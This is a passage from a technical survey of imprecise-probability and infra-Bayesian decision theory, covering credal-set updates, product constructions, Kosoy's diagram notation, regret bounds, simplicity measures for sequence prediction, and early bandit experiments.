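In one of their examples, the best guaranteed value is 66⅔ if nature commits at the start and 65½ if it never commits. When the agent can see the state, it gains nothing from remembering the past in such a model, and nature gains nothing from changing its choice. When the agent observes the state only partially, its next action may depend on earlier signals, and nature can do more harm by using those signals.

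The case of the refused ticket also depends on timing. The chance of heads for Y was fixed before the agent learned whether the coins matched, so the original set was right and the plan to buy was sound. The rectangular set would have been right if someone could have altered the coins after seeing whether they matched.

The guaranteed value also depends on whether nature sees the agent's action before choosing. Bovy and colleagues give an example in which this value is 30 if nature sees the action and 150 if it doesn't. As in the corridors, randomising can protect the agent only if nature has to choose first. Bovy and colleagues also found that existing algorithms for partially observed problems made different assumptions about this timing, often without stating them, so two algorithms could give different values for what looked like the same model.

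Allowing nature to keep changing its choice gives a safe lower bound and can make the calculation easier. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) calculate how far a finished policy's sensors can deviate from the model before the policy's value falls below a chosen limit. If the errors can change with the history, their algorithm takes polynomial time, because nature needs to track only the policy's limited memory. If the errors are unknown but fixed, the calculation may take exponential time. A builder can therefore run the easier test first and needs the harder one only if the policy fails it.

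## How infra-Bayesian agents combine hypotheses

The agent that refused the ticket could have kept to its plan if it had remembered the plan's value in the case that didn't happen. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, makes this information part of the agent's beliefs. Its hypotheses are credal sets, or a generalisation of them called infradistributions, and the theory has its own rules for combining hypotheses.

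### Hypotheses about part of the world

In the AXRP podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy discusses a sequence of bits in which the agent has hypotheses about the even-numbered bits but no idea about the odd-numbered ones. A Bayesian still has to assign probabilities to the odd bits, perhaps by treating them as fair coin tosses, and predicts poorly if, say, only a third of the odd bits are ones.

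For example, suppose the even bits are 0 with probability 0.6 and the odd bits are 1 with probability 1/3, all independently. Hypothesis A has the right probability for the even bits but treats the odd bits as fair, and hypothesis B does the reverse. A Bayesian who considers only these two will almost always favour B by a large factor after 2,000 bits, because the odd bits are further from fair. The Bayesian then treats the even bits as fair, although A was right about them.

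If each of two hypotheses is a credal set that leaves open the bits it doesn't describe, both are true and the agent can keep both. It combines them by taking their intersection, which contains the distributions that satisfy both.

The theory also has two ways to treat hypotheses as alternatives. Suppose one hypothesis gives a coin a chance of heads between 0.2 and 0.5, and another between 0.4 and 0.8:

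| Operation | Meaning | Chance of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection | Both hypotheses hold | 0.4–0.5 |
| Convex hull of the union | At least one holds, with no probabilities for which | 0.2–0.8 |
| Equal mixture | Each holds with probability 1/2 | 0.3–0.65 |

It may seem odd for an agent to put probabilities on hypotheses when it refuses to put them on the members of each hypothesis. One defence starts from a Bayesian prior that favours simple descriptions of the world but is too hard to compute with. Replacing each description with a manageable credal set that contains it gives a list of credal sets, each with a probability. The probabilities also let the agent accept worse performance on complicated hypotheses, which take longer to learn. An agent that rejects these probabilities can use a credal set of priors instead.

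### An update that remembers the other branch

In the earlier example, a ticket costs 0.45 and pays 1 if the fair coin X landed heads, and the other coin has an unknown chance q of heads. The agent starts with 0.45 to avoid negative numbers. It planned to buy the ticket whether or not the coins matched, and it now learns that they match.

| Decision after a match | Value from the match | Value from a mismatch, under the plan | Total | Lowest total |
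|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | q/2 | (1 − q)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Refuse | 0.225 | (1 − q)/2 | 0.725 − q/2 | 0.225 |

An infra-Bayesian agent buys as planned, because it counts what its plan would have earned after a mismatch as well as the payoffs in the match column. The mismatch earnings are large when q is small, which offsets the risk of buying. An agent that looked only at the match column would refuse to buy, because q might be 0.

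To store this amount, an infradistribution has pairs (m, b) as its members. Here m is a measure, which is like a probability distribution except that its total need not be 1, and b is a constant. Each pair gives a payoff f the value m(f) + b, where m(f) is the sum of f weighted by m. The lower expectation of f is the smallest of these values across the set. A credal set is the special case in which every measure has total 1 and every constant is 0.

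When an observation comes in, the agent changes each pair in two ways:

- It removes from m the outcomes that the observation rules out.
- It adds to b the value that those outcomes contributed under the plan.

It then rescales the set so that a guaranteed payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a guaranteed payoff of 1 is worth 1. In the example, this doubles the totals, so buying is worth 1 and refusing is worth 0.45. The constant represents value that the observation has already determined, as Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. If a hypothesis has only one member, the constant is the same for every option and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

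This solves the problem of the refused ticket without the larger rectangular set from the previous section, so the agent still treats X as fair when it plans. But like Hansen and Sargent's rule, the update depends on the plan.

That dependence is awkward for a modular model. A theorem in the theory shows that a hypothesis made of a module for one variable and a conditional module for another keeps this form after an update. Each row of the conditional module updates separately, using only the part of the observation and the payoffs that concerns that row, but updating the module for the first variable requires information from all the rows.

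In the ticket example, take Y as the first variable. Before the observation, its vacuous module gives any payoff f the lower expectation

min( f(heads), f(tails) ).

After a match, the updated module gives

min( f(heads), f(tails) + 1 ).

The extra 1 is there because, if Y landed tails, a mismatch would have meant that X landed heads and the ticket won. Y's module now contains the result of a bet on X, and a different bet would change that number. A team maintaining Y's module couldn't do this update without knowing what the agent had bet on X.

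### Semidirect, direct and free products

A conditional module in this theory is called an infrakernel, and it assigns a credal set, or more generally an infradistribution, to each input. The witness in the earlier network is an example, with one credal set over reports for each outcome of the coin toss. If the inputs form a continuous range, the sets must also vary continuously with the input.

The semidirect product joins a module for X to an infrakernel from X to Y. Its lower expectation is

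L(f) = L_X( L_{Y|x}( f(x, ·) ) ).

This is marginal extension again, where L_{Y|x} is the lower expectation under Y's set for that x. An agent can repeat it to build a hypothesis about a whole history, one step at a time.

The direct product is the special case in which Y's set is the same for every x. This gives the nested formula for one-way irrelevance, so for credal sets the direct product of X and Y is the irrelevant natural extension in which X is irrelevant to Y. The name can mislead readers used to ordinary probability, where taking the product of two distributions makes the variables independent in every sense.

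The theory also uses the free product, which assumes nothing about how the modules interact.

| Product | Does order matter? | Does grouping matter? | Which original modules does projection return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidirect | Yes | No, if each later module takes the earlier results as inputs | The module for X |
| Direct | Yes | No | Both |
| Free | No | No | Both |

The last column holds for every credal set. More general infradistributions also require that adding a constant to a payoff adds the same constant to its lower expectation. Without this condition, joining two hypotheses and then looking at only one of them may not recover the original hypothesis. The free product of two general infradistributions may not exist.

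A builder can construct both the strong product and the independent natural extension from the operations already described, though neither is among these products. The direct product of X and Y contains the joint distributions under which learning X leaves the distribution of Y inside Y's module. The direct product of Y and X contains those under which learning Y leaves the distribution of X inside X's module. If every result has positive lower probability, the intersection of these two sets is the independent natural extension.

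The builder can construct the strong product by taking each extreme point of X's module in turn and forming its direct product with Y, with Y first in the order. Each extreme point is a single precise distribution for X, so every member of the resulting set is a product distribution. The strong product is the convex hull of the union of these sets. This is easy to compute for two coins, but takes a lot of computation when many modules have many extreme points.

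### Kosoy's diagrams

In January 2023, Kosoy wrote down a diagram notation for building large infrakernels from smaller ones. Each module appears as a letter and each variable as a circle, and a squiggly line links a variable to the module that produces it. There are two kinds of arrow from a variable to another module:

- A **solid arrow** feeds the variable's value into the module, which may have a different credal set for each value.
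- A **dashed arrow** feeds in nothing, but the module's credal set must still hold after someone learns the variable's value.

The diagram represents every joint distribution that meets one requirement for each module. Conditioning the joint distribution on any combination of values on the module's incoming arrows, solid or dashed, must give a distribution of the module's own variables that lies in its credal set for the solid inputs. A slash through a circle means that variable is summed out of the final answer.

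Suppose a building's mains supply has failed with probability between 0.1 and 0.2, and its backup generator has failed with probability between 0.05 and 0.25. An alarm sounds if exactly one of them has failed. A diagram with two modules and a dashed arrow from the mains to the generator's module requires the mains to be irrelevant to the generator, meaning that the generator's chance of failure stays between 0.05 and 0.25 whether or not the mains has failed.

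To find the lower probability of the alarm, start with the generator. If the mains is down, the alarm sounds when the generator works, which has probability at least 0.75. If the mains is up, the alarm sounds when the generator has failed, which has probability at least 0.05. The first case should be as rare as possible, so the mains is down with probability 0.1:

0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.12.

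The upper probability is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.39. Changing the arrows changes the answer:

| Arrows between the two modules | Joint model | Probability of the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | Free product | 0–0.45 |
| Dashed, from mains to generator | Irrelevant natural extension | 0.12–0.39 |
| Dashed, from generator to mains | Irrelevant natural extension, other direction | 0.135–0.375 |
| Dashed, in both directions | Independent natural extension | 0.139–0.36 |

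This makes the notation well suited to joining modules, since a missing arrow means that the builder has made no judgement, whereas in a Bayesian network it is a claim of independence. A builder who forgets an arrow in one of Kosoy's diagrams therefore gets a wider interval rather than an unjustified assumption.

The strong product needs extra circles for two hidden variables, which the builder can add as settings. One selects an end point of the mains interval, and the other does the same for the generator. Both settings come from a vacuous module. A solid arrow runs from each setting to the module it controls, and dashed arrows require each module to hold whatever the other unit's setting and state are. Slashes then remove the two settings from the answer. The result contains the products and their mixtures, and the alarm has a probability between 0.14 and 0.35.

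These hidden variables serve the same purpose as Liell-Cock and Staton's named choices. A single hidden variable with solid arrows to both modules represents a shared unknown, such as a storm that affects the mains and the generator.

Queries are linear programmes, as in credal networks under irrelevance. The definition forbids an arrow from a variable back to the module that produced it, but it allows longer loops, which can make modules inconsistent. For example, if one module requires the generator to run exactly when the mains is down, and the other requires the mains to be down exactly when the generator isn't running, no joint distribution satisfies both requirements and the diagram represents an empty set. A builder who uses loops therefore has to check that the modules are consistent.

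### A logic for writing hypotheses

A diagram describes one hypothesis, but a learning agent needs many hypotheses and a way to favour the simpler ones. The standard ideal is AIXI, an uncomputable agent that considers every computable environment and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Infra-Bayesian logic, based on an idea of Kosoy's, was an attempt to write credal hypotheses as sentences, so that sentence length could measure simplicity as program length does in AIXI.

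In this logic, "and" takes the intersection of two sets and "or" takes the convex hull of their union. Other symbols represent coin tosses with known probabilities, and a hypothesis can specify how the state of the world changes after each action. The laws of "and" and "or" are weaker than usual, because "and" does not always distribute over "or". For example, the statement "the coin is fair, and it has two heads or two tails" is consistent, because the convex hull of "two heads" and "two tails" contains every distribution, including the fair coin. But "fair and two heads" and "fair and two tails" are both contradictions.

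The logic works when every variable has finitely many values and statements are only about those values. In one example, a process tries to swap between two hidden states, A and B, at each step, but may fail with probability up to 1/3. If it starts in A, the probability of A is between 0 and 1/3 after one step and between 4/9 and 1 after two. The excluded part of the range shrinks to 2/3 of its previous size at each step, so after ten steps the agent knows almost nothing about the current state.

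The researchers also wanted a higher-order version, in which statements could be about other statements. They didn't find a satisfactory meaning for it. A set of beliefs is a continuous object even if the underlying variable is a coin, so they needed "and" and the other operations to behave well on continuous spaces. They tried several candidates:

- **Continuous maps only.** This excludes "and" itself. Suppose one hypothesis fixes a number just below 1/2 and another fixes it just above. They contradict each other however close the numbers get, but at the limit they agree exactly, so the intersection jumps from impossible to certain.
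- **Discontinuous maps.** Translating a statement about an output into one about an input then gives different results in one step and in two.
- **Semicontinuous maps**, which allow jumps in one direction. The translation problem remains. In one example, the statement "at most 1/2" becomes "at most 1/3" if the researchers translate it through two functions at once, and "at most 2/3" if they do it one function at a time.
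- **Slightly wider sets.** Adding weakened versions of nearby distributions makes "and" continuous. But it can still magnify a small change in its inputs by at least 1.5, and a chain of such steps has no fixed limit on the magnification. Simply allowing more magnification brings the translation problem back.

The researchers were unsure whether these failures were technical or signs of a deeper problem. The translation problem seems especially serious for modular models, because a builder who connects modules in sequence relies on getting the same answer however they group the steps.

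### What such agents can learn

An infra-Bayesian agent measures its regret against the reward that a true hypothesis guarantees. If the hypothesis guarantees an average reward of 0.7 and the agent earns 0.6, its regret is 0.1 per step. A class of hypotheses is learnable if some way of choosing policies makes the average regret go to zero for every hypothesis in the class as the agent cares more about the distant future. An agent that optimises for a prior over a countable, learnable class will learn that class if the prior gives every hypothesis nonzero weight.

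The introductory series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* describes one use of such hypotheses. An agent can group the states of a detailed decision process into a few coarse states, use credal sets to represent its uncertainty about the details it no longer tracks, and still have a performance guarantee for the detailed process.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the most general results on how fast such agents learn. As in Kosoy and Pathak's setting, an adversary picks each outcome's distribution from a credal set that depends on the agent's action, and the adversary can take the past into account. One of the paper's examples is a household robot that has fairly exact probabilities for its own movements but only sets of probabilities for the behavior of the people around it.

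The central quantity, the decision-estimation coefficient, measures how much reward the agent may have to give up while its observations still fail to distinguish the hypotheses. The coefficient depends on a tolerance ε, which sets how closely a hypothesis must fit the agent's current estimate. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and estimation errors grow slowly enough, total regret over T rounds grows more slowly than T, at a rate such as T^0.75. If it shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can achieve such a rate.

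The method for estimating probabilities works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who bets against the market's probabilities when they lie outside the hypothesis's credal set. The method sets these probabilities so that the bettors' total wealth never grows. A bettor with a true hypothesis would profit whenever the probabilities were badly wrong, so the limit on wealth means they can't be badly wrong often. If there are N hypotheses, then with probability 1 − δ the total squared error relative to a true one is at most ln(2N/δ).

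Another bettor, a pessimistic one, guards against predictions that are too high. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 from some action, the action actually yields 0.8, and the market predicts 0.9. The prediction is consistent with the hypothesis but too high, so the pessimistic bettor profits by betting against it.

The market is relevant to modular models because several partial hypotheses can be true at once. A bettor whose hypothesis covers only the even bits never disagrees with the market about the odd ones, so it doesn't bet on them and they don't affect its wealth. Burgess and Cohen's models do something similar by abstaining. The bets therefore push the market towards probabilities that fit all the true partial hypotheses.

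The guarantee about reward is weaker, because it compares the agent with one hypothesis at a time. Suppose one hypothesis correctly predicts that the first of two bits will be 1, and another correctly predicts that the second will be 1. A bet that wins only if both are 1 is certain to win, but neither hypothesis guarantees this alone, so the regret bound doesn't either. Adding every combination of hypotheses to the list fixes this. For 20 partial hypotheses and δ = 0.05, the limit on squared error rises only from about 6.7 to 17.6, but the algorithm needs about a million bettors, one for each combination.

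None of the bounds in Appel and Kosoy's paper uses modular structure. For robust decision processes with S states, A actions and episodes of length H, their algorithm's regret over T episodes is at most about H√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors. The previous best bound grew as T^(2/3). A system with ten two-valued components has 1,024 joint states, and the new bound treats these as unrelated, so S contributes a factor of about 33,000. The algorithm is also too slow for practical use. Schnitzer and colleagues' learner needed less data because it used components, so a similar improvement may be possible for infra-Bayesian agents, but it would need a new proof.

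### Simplicity built from parts

The choice of hypotheses remains a problem even with good learning bounds. Kosoy's wider research programme, which *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) surveys, has led to work on "frugal compositional languages". The hope is for a language that builds large hypotheses out of small ones without making them too hard to learn. Manifund's *Theoretical research of inductive reasoning building on LTA*, a funding proposal that builds on this work, explains why such a language is needed. The usual measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data, and no algorithm can compute it.

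Kosoy introduced a different tool, ambiguous online learning, in a 2025 paper of that name, but wrote in its discussion that other approaches to compositional learning seemed more promising. The most concrete recent results on learning from parts are in Kosoy (2026), *Stringological sequence prediction I*. They concern fixed sequences of symbols and don't involve probabilities or credal sets.

One measure of simplicity in the paper is the size of the smallest straight-line program that produces a sequence. Such a program is a list of definitions that each join earlier pieces. For example, A = 01, B = AA and C = BB produce 01010101. Each further doubling adds one line, so about 20 lines produce a million symbols. A piece counts once toward the size, however often the program reuses it. For a program of size m and a sequence of length n, Kosoy's algorithm makes at most about m log n mistakes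 and stores about m log n bits. It uses LZ77, the compression method behind file formats such as zip.

A related measure counts the states of the smallest machine that can compute any symbol of a sequence from the digits of its position. The Thue–Morse sequence, which begins 01101001, needs two states because its symbol at each position, counting from 0, is 1 if the position has an odd number of ones in binary and 0 otherwise. This measure depends heavily on the number base, which is a serious drawback when nothing in the data singles out a base.

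Kosoy also proves when a measure of simplicity can support good prediction. The number of sequences of length n and complexity at most m must be at most 2^m, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. A language with too many short descriptions doesn't meet this condition, even if it looks natural.

Two sequels consider other ways to combine pieces. Kosoy's *Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026) includes programs that interleave pieces instead of joining them end to end, so the even and odd positions can follow separate rules. The algorithm for that paper's measure of simplicity makes few mistakes but has no useful limit on memory. *Stringological sequence prediction III* (Kosoy, 2026) restricts how the pieces may interleave and obtains an algorithm that is fast and needs little memory on highly structured sequences. Whether this loss of generality can be avoided is an open question.

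These algorithms don't yet solve the problem with the even and odd bits. If the even bits follow a simple rule and the odd bits are random, the whole sequence is complex, and the bound on mistakes isn't useful for the even bits. A credal hypothesis can describe the even bits alone, but so far the fast algorithms work only for hypotheses that predict every bit.

### The first experiments

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. It chooses among a few actions, one decision at a time, and stores only the extreme points of its infradistribution. When they gave it a hypothesis with a single member, it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent on four two-armed bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses between two options with random rewards.

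In another test, the first arm paid 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism could choose new probabilities at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. Its worst possible regret is 0.3 per step, compared with 0.5 for an agent that always chooses the first arm.

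Each Bayesian agent in this comparison was certain that the truth lay at one corner of the allowed range. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm. The test therefore shows that a Bayesian agent needs an extra assumption and that a bad one can lead to poor choices, but not that a sensible Bayesian would do worse.

They also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, in which it can take a closed box alone or take a second box as well. A predictor puts 10 in the closed box only if it expects the agent to take just that box, and the second box always holds 1. Taking only the closed box is better if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the agent made the best choice at every accuracy they tried. But the agent had nothing to learn, because it already knew the predictor's accuracy and all the payoffs.

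The most informative test was a two-armed bandit with a possible trap. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent wasn't told which was which. In a risky world, the arm with the higher chance of reward also had a small chance of losing 1,000. The Bayesian agent assigned a probability to the world being risky, which was badly wrong in some runs, while the infra-Bayesian agent did not assign one.

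| Chance that the world is risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 0.99 | Bayesian, assumes 0.99 | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 0.99 | Bayesian, assumes 0.01 | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 0.01 | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 0.01 | Bayesian, assumes 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The figures fit runs of 100 pulls with a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm, which would mean an average loss of 9.6 per pull of that arm. On that reading, the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled it once, and the misinformed Bayesian more than 60 times. A Bayesian using Thompson sampling, which picks each action with the probability that it is best, did almost as badly with the wrong prior.

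In a mostly safe world, the infra-Bayesian agent learned which arm gave more reward but avoided it out of caution, giving up 0.4 on nearly every pull. A Bayesian with the right prior did as well in the risky world and far better in the safe one, so the infra-Bayesian agent's advantage depends on having poor information about the risk.

The experiments don't test how to join modules. In the interval bandit, an arm's value depends only on that arm's own probabilities, so the direct, free and strong products all give the same answer. The program handles only small sets of hypotheses and single decisions with finitely many outcomes. The choice of product can change what the agent does when decisions span several steps, which Aryal and colleagues list among the next things to attempt.
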